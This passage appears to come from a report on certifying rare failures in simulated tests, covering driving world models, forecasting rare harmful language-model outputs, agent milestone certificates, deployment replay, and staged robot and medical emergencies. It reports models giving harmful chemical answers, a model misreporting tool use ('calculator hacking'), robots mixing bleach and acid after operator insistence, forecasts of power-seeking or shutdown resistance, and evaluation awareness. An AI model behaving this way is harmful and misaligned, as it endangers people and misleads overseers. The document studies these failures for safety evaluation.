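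In the best-known work in this area, published in *Nature* in 2023, Feng and colleagues trained the vehicles around the automated car to make dangerous moves at critical moments. They removed uneventful stretches from the training data so that these vehicles learned only from moments that affected safety. They reported that this method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than simulating natural traffic. However, the estimated crash rate is still only as accurate as the model of how people normally drive.

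Other researchers use adversarial scenario generation, which searches for the scenarios in which the car performs worst without estimating how common such failures are. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program rewarded for causing crashes may exploit a flaw in the simulator or keep producing one narrow type of crash. Two crashes can also receive the same score even though one car detected the obstacle too late and the other steered erratically. The paper's method looks for the driving system's weakness by examining which parts of the scene influenced the system and how uncertain its decisions were. It then generates scenarios aimed at that weakness and retrains the system on them.

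Do and colleagues report that the retrained systems are more robust. This result is about training. To certify the retrained car, a developer needs to test it on new scenarios, for the same reason that an examiner should not reuse the case a resident has just practised. The developer also cannot calculate a crash rate from a list of crashes found by adversarial search, because the search does not record how often each scenario would occur on real roads.

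### Generated driving worlds

In a conventional driving simulator, engineers program the roads, the vehicles and the physics. A world model instead learns from video to predict how a scene will develop, including how it will respond to the car's actions. In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos, so the Waymo model can depict events that the company's cars have hardly ever encountered. Examples in the announcement include a tornado, furniture floating in a flooded cul-de-sac, an elephant, and a broken-down truck blocking the road.

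Waymo trained the model further to produce lidar readings (distances measured with lasers) as well as camera images. Engineers can make the simulated car take a different route from the recorded drive, rearrange the road and the other traffic, or describe a scene in words. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

This greatly widens the range of emergencies that a developer can stage, but checking that they are realistic is much harder. Engineers qualify a flight simulator by comparing it with recorded flights, but if no Waymo car has driven towards a tornado, there are no sensor readings to compare with the generated ones. The announcement gives many examples but no measurements of accuracy. If a car copes well with a generated elephant, that elephant may still have reflected laser light wrongly or moved unlike a real one. The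 developer also cannot convert the result into a crash rate without knowing how often elephants appear on the roads where the cars drive.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, reviewed 200 papers on world models and found reasons for caution about the whole approach. These models reproduce patterns from their training videos without solving the equations of motion. Objects can appear or vanish without cause, collisions can look physically wrong, and the same action can have different effects at different times. Only 6 of the 163 papers that built a model let other software query the state of objects while the simulation ran. With most world models, a tester therefore has to work out from the generated video how fast two cars were moving when they hit each other, which a conventional simulator can report directly.

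Zeng and Dong (2026) warn in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* that better visual quality in a simulation does not always lead to safer driving when the car's actions affect what happens next.

### Models that learned from safe drives

Most driving data comes from careful drivers, who usually resolve dangerous situations before anyone is hurt. A world model trained on this data therefore learns from many near misses but almost no collisions. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tests whether this makes the models predict safe outcomes too often.

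The researchers took dashcam footage of 100 real accidents and gave two existing models, Vista and GEM, a single frame from shortly before each collision. The models also received the path the camera car took, but not how anyone else moved. Starting from half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in 9 of the 100 scenes and GEM in 12. Very little can prevent a crash in the last half-second, so uncertainty about the future does not by itself explain why the models failed to generate most of the collisions.

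The researchers also looked at what the models generated instead of the crashes. Most often, the generated car left the path it was supposed to follow, for example by stopping. In other videos, the car ahead kept pace so that the gap never closed, or the scene froze. Sometimes the other vehicle vanished. A tester who saw only the generated videos might credit the driving system with handling a danger that the simulator had removed.

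The researchers then trained their own model on about 6,200 clips of crashes and 9,400 of ordinary driving, giving extra weight to the parts of the image that showed other road users. Half a second before impact, this model generated a collision in 86 of the 100 scenes. Some of that advantage may come from familiarity, since the training crashes and the test scenes came from the same collection of dashcam videos. However, the model generated collisions in only 4 of 50 safe clips from that collection, so it had not simply learned to associate this kind of footage with crashes.

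Correcting the bias also improved decisions. The researchers used 200 scenes from the public benchmark NAVSIM in which two driving systems proposed different paths and only one path succeeded. They used each world model to predict the results of both paths and pick one. The average driving score was 0.637 with Vista and 0.783 with the new model. Always picking the better path would have scored 0.959.

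They also drove a research van slowly towards a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart, with a human at the wheel, and checked which action each model favoured at ten moments in each of six trials. Once the dummy had begun to cross, the new model favoured braking every time and Vista only 30 per cent of the time. Before the dummy moved, Vista always correctly favoured continuing, while the new model would have braked too early in 10 per cent of cases. The test was limited to six low-speed trials, and neither model controlled the van, but it showed the same failure as the accident videos.

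If the simulator in the cut-in example showed only 9 per cent of the crashes that should occur, this bias would reduce the safety estimate from 5 per 100 million kilometres to less than 0.5. The developer could run the simulator for years without discovering the error, because every run would have the same bias.

The corrected model isn't suitable for measuring a crash rate either. It generated a false collision in at most 1 per cent of clips from a standard set of ordinary driving, which is low enough to be useful for choosing between two paths. But if one real clip in 10,000 ends in a crash, a 1 per cent error rate would add about 100 false crashes to the one genuine crash in every 10,000 generated clips. The apparent crash rate would then be about a hundred times too high.

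The paper did not test Waymo's model, which may be less biased because Genie 3 was trained on far more varied video. Waymo's engineers can also specify what other vehicles do, rather than rely on the model to predict a dangerous move. The Wisconsin researchers tried this with their own model in 158 scenes, each with a set path for a vehicle or pedestrian to follow. Vehicles moved sideways about 96 per cent as far as instructed and pedestrians about 84 per cent. Specifying the movement therefore produces the dangerous move much more reliably, although the test becomes somewhat easier when a pedestrian steps out less far than intended.

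### Which simulated crashes count

Someone has to decide which generated failures are real evidence about the car. In *WM-Cov*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose separately counting the conditions a tester requested, the conditions the simulator produced, and the runs that were plausible and not duplicates. A request for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night might produce a daytime scene with no pedestrians. If the car drives through it safely, the run is not evidence of how the car handles pedestrians at night. In their main experiment, the simulator produced everything they requested in 304 of 360 runs, or 84 per cent.

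They also suggest that a tester can stop once further runs add no new conditions or kinds of valid failure, the estimated failure rate is reasonably precise, and few runs contain artefacts (simulator errors). This is much better than stopping after a fixed number of runs, but it cannot detect a gap in the simulator itself. If a world model could not simulate two cars colliding, for example, new kinds of failure would soon stop appearing, and testing could end with a misleadingly good result.

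### Virtual tests and statistical certificates

Regulators have begun to accept simulated driving as evidence. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, allow virtual tests but require manufacturers to show that the simulation is credible. This requirement resembles the one to qualify a flight simulator. It is easiest to meet for events that engineers can also stage on a test track. For example, a manufacturer can stage a cut-in with a dummy vehicle and compare it with the simulated version, but checking a generated tornado is much harder.

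Even a credible simulator does not determine how low the failure rate has to be. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) argue that major AI rules, including the EU's AI Act, require developers to control risk without stating an acceptable level in numbers. They propose a two-stage certificate. A regulator first sets a maximum failure probability, δ, and the range of conditions the certificate covers. The developer then uses statistical sampling to show that the system's failure probability is below δ within that range.

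Their example is an emergency braking system that has to recognise pedestrians. They borrow a limit from aviation of one failure in a billion hours (δ = 10⁻⁹) and divide it among causes such as glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise:

$$\sum_i \omega_i \, P(\text{failure} \mid \text{condition}_i) \le \delta$$

Here $\omega_i$ is how often the car meets condition $i$. The developer takes images in which the system correctly detects a pedestrian, adds many random variations of glare or noise to each, and records how confident the system becomes in its most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal curve, possibly after a mathematical adjustment, the developer can use the curve to calculate the probability that a variation will cause an error. The developer then averages this probability over many images and adds a margin for sampling error.

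Setting the limit before the test prevents the developer from later choosing a standard that the system happens to meet. The method also needs no access to the neural network's internals, so an independent examiner could repeat the test. But Levy and Perl describe the braking case as a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate for a real braking system.

The numbers suggest that a limit of 10⁻⁹ is out of reach for this method. Levy and Perl calculate the margin for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for how far a sample average can be from the true one. For 99 per cent confidence that the margin is at most *t*, it requires

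$$n \ge \frac{\ln 100}{2t^2}$$

images. With *t* = 10⁻⁹, that is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. A computer that processed a million images a second would take around 73,000 years.

Relying on the normal curve is also risky at this level, because a probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the average. A few thousand samples can show that the curve fits well near the middle, but they give almost no information about its fit that far out. In earlier tests on small networks, the method came within 1 per cent of the exact answer. In a test on a language model, it was off by 0.17 percentage points, which is excellent for most purposes but more than a million times larger than one in a billion.

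Even a successful certificate would cover less than a driver might assume. The test starts with images in which the system already detects the pedestrian, so it leaves out any pedestrian the system misses in clear conditions. The limit is a rate per hour, but the test measures errors per image, and a camera takes many thousands of images an hour. The developer also has to know how often glare and scratches occur in real driving, just as importance sampling requires knowing how often cut-ins occur. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks and conditions outside the defined range, and suggest that the car monitor for unfamiliar conditions and stop safely when it detects them.

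## Forecasting a language model's rarest failures from its test results

A model that passes a million test prompts without a failure could still fail 30,000 times in ten billion, partly because a pass-or-fail test discards information. Some of the prompts that a model refuses come much closer than others to getting a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how close each test prompt came and use the closest ones to forecast the worst failures among far more prompts.

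### Extending a line from the highest scores

A language model chooses each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues start with the probability, *p*, that a given prompt produces a bad response. A developer can estimate *p* by running the prompt many times. If the bad response is a specific sentence, the developer can calculate *p* exactly from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word, even if the model never produces the sentence.

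Jones and colleagues then turn *p* into a score, using natural logarithms:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

A higher score means a riskier prompt. The score can rise without limit while *p* stays below 100 per cent, so extending a line of scores never gives an impossible probability. They take the ten highest scores in the test, plot each against its rarity (the top score among 1,000 prompts has a rarity of about 1 in 1,000), and fit a straight line. If $Q(n)$ is the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds, the line is

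$$Q(n) = c + d\,\log n$$

where the test results determine *c* and *d*.

Suppose that one test prompt in 100 has a *p* above 0.01 per cent, and one in 1,000 has a *p* above 0.1 per cent. The score rises by 0.288 between these two points, so the line adds 0.288 for every further tenfold increase in rarity:

| Rarity of the prompt | Score | Probability of the bad response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | −2.22 | 0.01% |
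| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.64 | 0.56% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.36 | 2.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.07 | 5.4% |

If the developer ran each of the 1,000 test prompts once, the model would almost certainly produce no bad response. But a million prompts in deployment would include about 10,000 that each had at least a 0.01 per cent chance of producing one, enough for one bad response on average. The riskiest prompt would produce a bad response about one time in 20, so a user who found it could repeat it until it worked.

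Small errors in the measured points cause larger errors in the forecast as the line extends further. If the figure for one prompt in 1,000 were 0.2 per cent, the forecast for one in a million would be 15 per cent. If it were 0.05 per cent, the forecast would be 1.4 per cent.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, they generated 100,000 prompts asking for harmful information. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the true probability for the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they went from 900 prompts to 90,000.

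The forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. If 72 per cent of them were within a factor of ten, the others must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. In many of these cases, the forecast and the actual probability were both tiny. Only 34 per cent of the forecasts were too low, but those are the dangerous ones because they give the developer false confidence.

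Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues ran each prompt at least 100 times and counted the answers that contained a key piece of harmful information. Their forecasts gave warning in 75 per cent of the cases where no test prompt produced such answers more than half the time but a later prompt did.

They also forecast how often a model answering multiple-choice questions would choose to seek power or resist being shut down, across up to 90,000 different sets of instructions. The forecasts for the worst instructions were off by an average of 5 percentage points. A model may act differently in an open-ended task.

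The longest of these extrapolations was about 1,000-fold, the same as going from 1,000 prompts to a million in the example. Nobody has checked a millionfold extrapolation, such as from 1,000 prompts to a billion, in this way.

### When the line is wrong

The forecast assumes that the highest scores keep rising at the same rate all the way to deployment scale. It also assumes that the test includes the kinds of prompt that will be most dangerous in deployment.

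Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that works 90 per cent of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no such prompt. If it contains none, every point on the line comes from ordinary prompts. The line in the example gives a figure of 0.56 per cent for the worst prompt in 10,000, but the true figure would be 90 per cent.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They counted a response as bad if it began with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, making each forecast from 44 prompts and taking the median error over 200 random draws. The forecast was too low for all eleven models at some deployment sizes. At the worst size for each model, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast.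 Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

Forty-four prompts is a small test, and Jones and colleagues found that forecasts generally improved with more. But Schwarzer and Niekum, using a similar score on the smallest Qwen model, found that the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. They suspect that the scores level off near a maximum while the line keeps rising. Because the forecast can be too low or too high depending on the size of the test, a developer can't correct it by adding a fixed safety margin.

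A forecast can still be wrong when deployment prompts resemble the test prompts overall. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of scores can be almost identical by standard statistical measures, yet their most extreme scores can differ by any amount if the deployment is large enough.

### Training a model to fail predictably

To remedy this, Schwarzer and Niekum change the model so that a straight line fits its highest scores. At each training step, they randomly divide a large set of prompts into a small mock test and a large mock deployment. They fit the line to the mock test, then adjust the model to reduce the squared error between the line and the highest scores in the mock deployment.

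A model could also become more predictable by failing more often. In one run without a safeguard, the forecast improved but the highest probability of failure rose from 11 per cent to more than 50 per cent. The main version of the method therefore leaves out any adjustment meant to raise a prompt's score.

In their first experiment, a small language model is told never to reveal a password, and users try to extract it. About one prompt in 300 is an attack optimised by computer, so a test of 44 prompts usually contains none and a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. Training cut the forecasts' squared error by a factor of about 60 on passwords the researchers had held back. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of more than 50 before training and less than two afterwards. Ordinary safety training, which only lowers the chance of a leak, cut the squared error by a factor of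 less than six.

The second experiment used a simulated agent crossing a grid that occasionally contained many traps. The method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, about as much as ordinary training to improve the agent's performance (a factor of 15). The method did better only after a statistical correction to both forecasts, which raised its factor to 52 and that of ordinary training to 26.

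The gains on real prompts are smaller. Schwarzer and Niekum's first attempts on the toxic prompts damaged the models so badly that they answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version left 79 of 80 ordinary answers normal and cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, which means the typical error, measured in orders of magnitude, shrank by a little under half.

Training a model on a score can also make the score a worse measure of safety. The password score covers only the start of the reply, so a model could learn to leak the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a larger model before and after training. The model leaked the password 388 times before training and never afterwards. A harder limitation is that the training prompts have to include the rare, dangerous kinds, so the method offers little protection against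 a kind nobody has collected.

### How likely one prompt is to go wrong

A harmful answer can be worded in countless ways, so the probability of one fixed sentence is a poor measure of the probability of harm. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how likely a model is to give any harmful answer to a given prompt. They began with 313 harmful requests that made no attempt to get around the model's safeguards. The open model Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of them when it always chose the most probable next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests.

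Generating 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues instead make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activity away from refusal. They sample answers from that version and reweight them by importance sampling, as in the simulated driving tests. Their estimates match those from ordinary sampling but require 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With 500 answers, they can estimate a harmful answer's probability when it is about 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary answers would have a 5 per cent chance of including a harmful one.

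Rewording a request can greatly change the probability that a model gives a harmful answer. The model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia, and a 19 per cent chance when the request was reworded. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the probability is low for another.

Angell and colleagues also used estimates for 30 per cent of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case among the rest, and the predictions were reliable. The test was easy, though, because they divided the rewordings at random, so most requests probably had versions in both groups. The second group was also only about twice the size of the first, which made prediction easier. The method requires access to the model's weights and an automated judge that detects harm, and they tested it only on single exchanges.

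Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blend a model with a less safe version of itself. They measure how often several blends comply with a harmful request, then extend the trend to estimate how often the original model would. With up to 30 times fewer answers, the method was as good as ordinary sampling at identifying which requests the model would ever comply with. A commenter on their post pointed out that the method can miss a failure that is more common in the original model than in the less safe one.

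All of these estimates can be too high or too low. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate guaranteed bounds on the probability of a harmful answer to a single prompt. Their upper bound works like the rule of three but at 99 per cent confidence, so 10,000 harmless answers show only that the probability is below about 1 in 1,900. For the lower bound, they search for harmful answers the model could give and add up the probabilities of those they find. The true probability cannot be less than this total, however they search. A developer can therefore prove that the probability exceeds a limit, but a search that finds no harmful answers does not prove that the model is safe.

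### Certificates for agents that work in steps

Some dangerous tasks, such as an AI agent acquiring money and setting up its own servers, have many steps. An agent rarely completes the whole task in a test, so testers divide the task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state before each one. If the agent fails every time, the result is called a "clean sheet". In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what testers can conclude from a clean sheet about an agent that can keep trying after release.

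An agent's chance of finishing a task with several milestones depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. Suppose there are four milestones and the agent has a 1 per cent chance of passing each on any attempt. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing within 100 attempts is about one in a million. If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in any order, and the chance is 1.8 per cent.

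Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to a published test from 2024, in which two Gemini models each failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. If an agent had an 8.8 per cent chance of passing each milestone, it would fail all 40 attempts only 2.5 per cent of the time (0.912⁴⁰ ≈ 0.025). Of all the pass rates that the record allows at 97.5 per cent confidence, these equal ones give the highest chance of passing all four milestones in a row, which the agent must do if every failure sends it back to the start. Four successes in a row can begin at any of *B* − 3 points in *B* attempts, so the chance of finishing is at most

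$$(B-3) \times 0.0881^4$$

which stays below 1 per cent up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same clean sheet covers only 10 attempts.

The amount of testing needed differs even more over a long deployment. Testers need about 1,200 failed attempts to certify that an agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of success over a million attempts at four milestones if it always starts again, but about 16 million if it keeps its progress. Many software agents can save files between attempts, so they are probably closer to the second case.

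The certificate is valid only if the agent has to pass the milestones in order, with no other route to the goal, and every attempt counts towards the limit. Testers must also fix the number of tests and the rule for passing before they see any results. In deployment, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone must never be higher than it was in the test, whatever has happened so far.

This last condition is the hardest to meet, and the test does not check it. An agent may learn from its failures, or reach a milestone better prepared than the testers' version of the agent. Its successes may also share a cause. Suppose the agent passes every milestone in 1 per cent of deployments, perhaps because the user is an expert, and none in the others. Each milestone then has a 1 per cent pass rate. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.01 per cent chance of passing two milestones in two attempts,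 but the actual chance is 1 per cent. The 29 scenarios run with a single anaesthetist are misleading for the same reason.

### What a certifier could claim

A forecast from the highest risk scores would give a certifier a best estimate of how likely a specific bad response is, provided deployment prompts resemble the test prompts. It is more useful for stopping a release than for approving one. If the riskiest prompt in a million is allowed at most a 0.1 per cent chance of producing the response, a forecast of 5 per cent is a good reason to delay, because it would have to be at least 50 times too high for the model to meet the limit. A forecast of 0.05 per cent is a poor reason to approve, because an error of ordinary size could mean the true figure is above the limit.

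Staged deployment lets the certifier check the forecasts. The developer could forecast the highest score in the next stage, release the model to that many users, and compare the forecast with the actual highest score. Several accurate forecasts would reasonably support the next tenfold expansion, unless that expansion brought in a new kind of user. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast throughout deployment, which would also help as users change their prompts.

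The certifier could state with 97.5 per cent confidence that an agent has at most a 1 per cent chance of completing a particular task within 169 attempts. The certifier would also have to state in the certificate that this holds only if every failure sends the agent back to the start and the agent never does better than it did in the test.

These claims cover only the behaviour and the kinds of prompt that testers chose. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* sets the more ambitious goal of estimating the probability of a catastrophic failure without first finding an input that causes it.

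## Simulated deployments and staged emergencies for AI models

Test prompts reliably predict how a model will behave after release only if they resemble what users will send. Developers can take realistic prompts from conversations people have had with an earlier model. In deployment simulation, the developer cuts off each recorded conversation after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's releases in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026).

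### Replaying real conversations

The team first draws conversations at random from recent use of the current model, with identifying details removed. The new model writes the next reply in each one, and an automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. The team then finalizes the instructions for a grader, another language model that labels each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast rate of that misbehaviour. After the release, the team runs the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

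For example, GPT-5.2 produced hateful content in 17.8 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted that the rate would rise to 25.1 with the model's successor, GPT-5.4, but it rose to 39.0.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deceiving users about the model's use of tools. For three of the releases, they compared the forecast rate of each kind with the real rate. Across these 60 pairs, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

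That figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. In every release, sexual content was more than 20 times as common as extremist content, so even a crude forecast would put the two in the right order. Williams and colleagues publish the previous model's rates, the simulated rates and the new model's rates for nine kinds of disallowed content. Across 27 pairs of rates, the new model's rates correlate at about 0.83 with the previous model's and at about 0.89 with the simulated ones.

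The strictest test was on GPT-5.4, for which the team registered its forecasts before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes. Overall, the simulation did not beat the assumption that every rate would stay the same (p = 0.66). It was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Among the 11 kinds whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer for 8, but a developer does not know in advance which kinds those will be.

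The simulation predicted changes better than OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Of the 13 larger changes in disallowed content across the three releases, the simulation predicted the right direction for 12 and the usual test for 7.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the replay system and the real product. Without them, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues say they have since fixed the difference they think was mainly responsible. The mannequin whose oxygen reading falls too late has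 a similar fault, since it also looks right but responds wrongly.

Agents that edit files and send requests are harder to replay, because the result of each action depends on the state of other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools, drawing on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A third model tried to identify the real session in pairs of real and simulated ones. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time. Once the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code, records of past tool results and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

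### Failures rarer than the sample

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of it appearing at all is about 10 per cent, and the audit could still miss it. After GPT-5.4's release, the team searched about 700,000 real replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. Even with their assumption that the audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times, the search could rule out only behaviours more common than about 1 in 35,000 replies. A behaviour just below that limit would occur about 28,000 times in a billion replies.

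A larger sample would help, as would oversampling riskier conversations and correcting for it, as in the simulated driving tests. But the recorded conversations are with an older model. If the new model can control a bank account, they won't include the requests people make once they know it can. The replay also covers only the next reply, so it can miss what happens when a user tries something else after a refusal. The same grader produces both the forecast and the real rate, so if it overlooks some kind of harm in both, the forecast will still look accurate.

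### Staging the failure on purpose

Testers can study a rare failure by creating the situation that might cause it. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato and colleagues, 2019) was an early demonstration using reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agents drove a simulated car or controlled a simulated human body. Random testing could miss their failures entirely, sometimes even when it used as much computing as training had. Earlier versions of the agents had failed more often, so the researchers used those failures to learn which starting situations were dangerous. They then tested the finished agents mainly in such situations and found failures in minutes or hours instead of days.

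The researchers could also estimate how often the agents failed, because they knew how often each starting situation came up in the simulator. Testers of a language model rarely know how often users will send a given prompt, so when they find one that defeats a safeguard, they learn that the failure can happen but usually not how often it will.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) stages emergencies for general-purpose models that control robots. It includes eleven tasks in which something in the scene makes a normally harmless instruction dangerous. In one, an operator asks the robot to prepare a laboratory buffer, but the two bottles contain bleach and hydrochloric acid, which produce chlorine gas when mixed. In another, the only free place to put down a knife is a child's toy box. The right response is to decline and tell a person.

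Each task comes in six versions, from a written question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated robot arm. Every version gives the model the information it needs to spot the hazard. If the model declines, the operator insists up to three times. Six models completed 11,480 episodes, including some with no hazard and some with a safe way to do the job. The table shows how often each model carried out the dangerous action, and how often it failed to complete a harmless version of the task.

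| Model | Dangerous action, written question | Dangerous action, simulated arm | Harmless task not completed, simulated arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% | 5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% | 11% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1% | 1% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4% | 0% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 25% | 23% | 5% |

Across all six models, the rate of dangerous actions rose from 14 to 47 per cent. The whole increase came from the three open-weight models. A tester who only asked DeepSeek's model what a robot should do would have judged it about as safe as the GPT models.

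In 73 per cent of the unsafe episodes, the model had identified the hazard before acting. In one run of the buffer task, DeepSeek's model noted that the mixture would release chlorine gas, then poured it anyway and planned to mention the gas in its report. When Claude Fable 5.2 controlled a robot, it carried out the dangerous action on the first request in only 2 of 220 episodes, but did so in 54 more after the operator insisted. Across all the models, most reversals followed the operator's first reassurance, which contained no new information about the hazard.

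The 47 per cent figure averages conditional failure rates over eleven situations that Alt chose, so it does not predict how often robots will cause harm. With the simulated arm, the models took the dangerous action in 5 per cent of episodes on one task and 98 per cent on another. Different tasks could easily have halved or doubled the average.

### AI in simulated medical emergencies

Language models can do well on written emergency cases. In *AI in the Hot Seat*, seven models from 2024 and five early-career heart specialists answered 12 difficult cases involving heart attacks. Thirty experienced specialists scored the anonymised answers. The doctors averaged 80.7, while the models ranged from 59.0 for Gemini to 87.4 for ChatGPT.

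A good written plan is weak evidence that the same model would carry it out. Most of the Danish teams that meant to hyperventilate a simulated patient failed to do so. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that the gap between stated and actual behavior may be wide for AI too. They point out that a questionnaire states the important facts in a few sentences and offers a few answers, while an agent at work has to find those facts among messages, files and readings, and then act through tools over many steps. They present this difference as a reason for doubt and call for more experiments. SayDo's results for the open models support their argument.

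The Clinical Environment Simulator is a more realistic test, which puts an AI agent in charge of an emergency department for several hours. Patients arrive at different times and can deteriorate, test results take time, and beds and staff are limited. In *Asclepius*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 on ten shifts of twelve patients each. It averaged 4.39 out of 5 for diagnosis but only 2.94 for critical actions and 3.34 for timeliness. Agents often reached the right diagnosis and then ordered no specific treatment, or only some of the drugs the patient needed.

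Yuan and colleagues then had a second agent study six of the shifts and repeatedly rewrite the first agent's operating manual. They also added a library of treatments and three helpers for particular decisions. On the four shifts the second agent had never seen, the score for critical actions rose by 0.63 (p = 0.024). Timeliness rose by 0.31, which could be due to chance. Testing on unseen shifts makes this a fair measurement of the improved agent, although all ten shifts came from the same simulator.

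*HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) presents 195 emergency-medicine tasks in which a model reads and changes simulated hospital records. A run scores zero if the model breaks any safety-critical rule, for example by ordering a blood thinner for a patient whose main artery may be tearing. This scoring avoids the flaw in the checklist that a candidate could pass without giving dantrolene. Claude Opus 4.6 broke at least one such rule in 27.5 per cent of runs and GPT-5.4 in 34.0 per cent.

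Dent ran every task three times. Opus 4.6 succeeded at least once on 37.9 per cent of the tasks but all three times on only 13.8 per cent. Elsewhere, Dent's research programme requires clinical AI to score at least 95 per cent on a measure of this kind of consistency before deployment.

A pass is reliable only if the simulator and the scoring are reliable. Dent fixed six bugs in the test system during development, and a different model looked stronger afterwards. A language model scored many of the criteria. Dent checked 44 of these against the computer's log of the tested model's actions, and the scores matched the log only 76 per cent of the time. In most of the mismatches, the scoring model had given credit for actions that were not in the log.

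According to Yuan and colleagues, the creators of the Clinical Environment Simulator argue that clinical AI should be tested in simulations that run over time, with several patients and time-sensitive treatment. The proposal is meant to improve measurement; to certify an AI this way, a regulator would also need evidence that the simulated patients respond as real ones do. *VentAgent* (2026) points out that most medical agents still work without live feedback from a patient's body. Simulation software could supply that feedback, but even Pulse, an open-source model of the whole body, is described in its own documentation as "not necessarily for high fidelity predictive purposes", according to *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026).

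Some simulated patients test whether the AI recognises an emergency. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), a language model plays patients with an unusual emergency who play down their symptoms, blame harmless causes and resist advice to go to hospital. This comes closer to the hardest part of handling malignant hyperthermia, which is recognising it, than a scenario in which the crisis is obvious.

### When a model can tell that it is a test

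Anaesthetists and pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong, and a language model can also detect signs that a situation is a test. This is called evaluation awareness, and it can make test results misleading if the model behaves differently as a result.

The simplest measure of test awareness is how often the model mentions a possible test without prompting. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's reasoning included such remarks in 0.018 per cent of real conversations, but in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of samples from two groups of safety tests. Rates in replayed conversations were much closer to those in real use, within a factor of 2.6 on all three of the team's measures of awareness.

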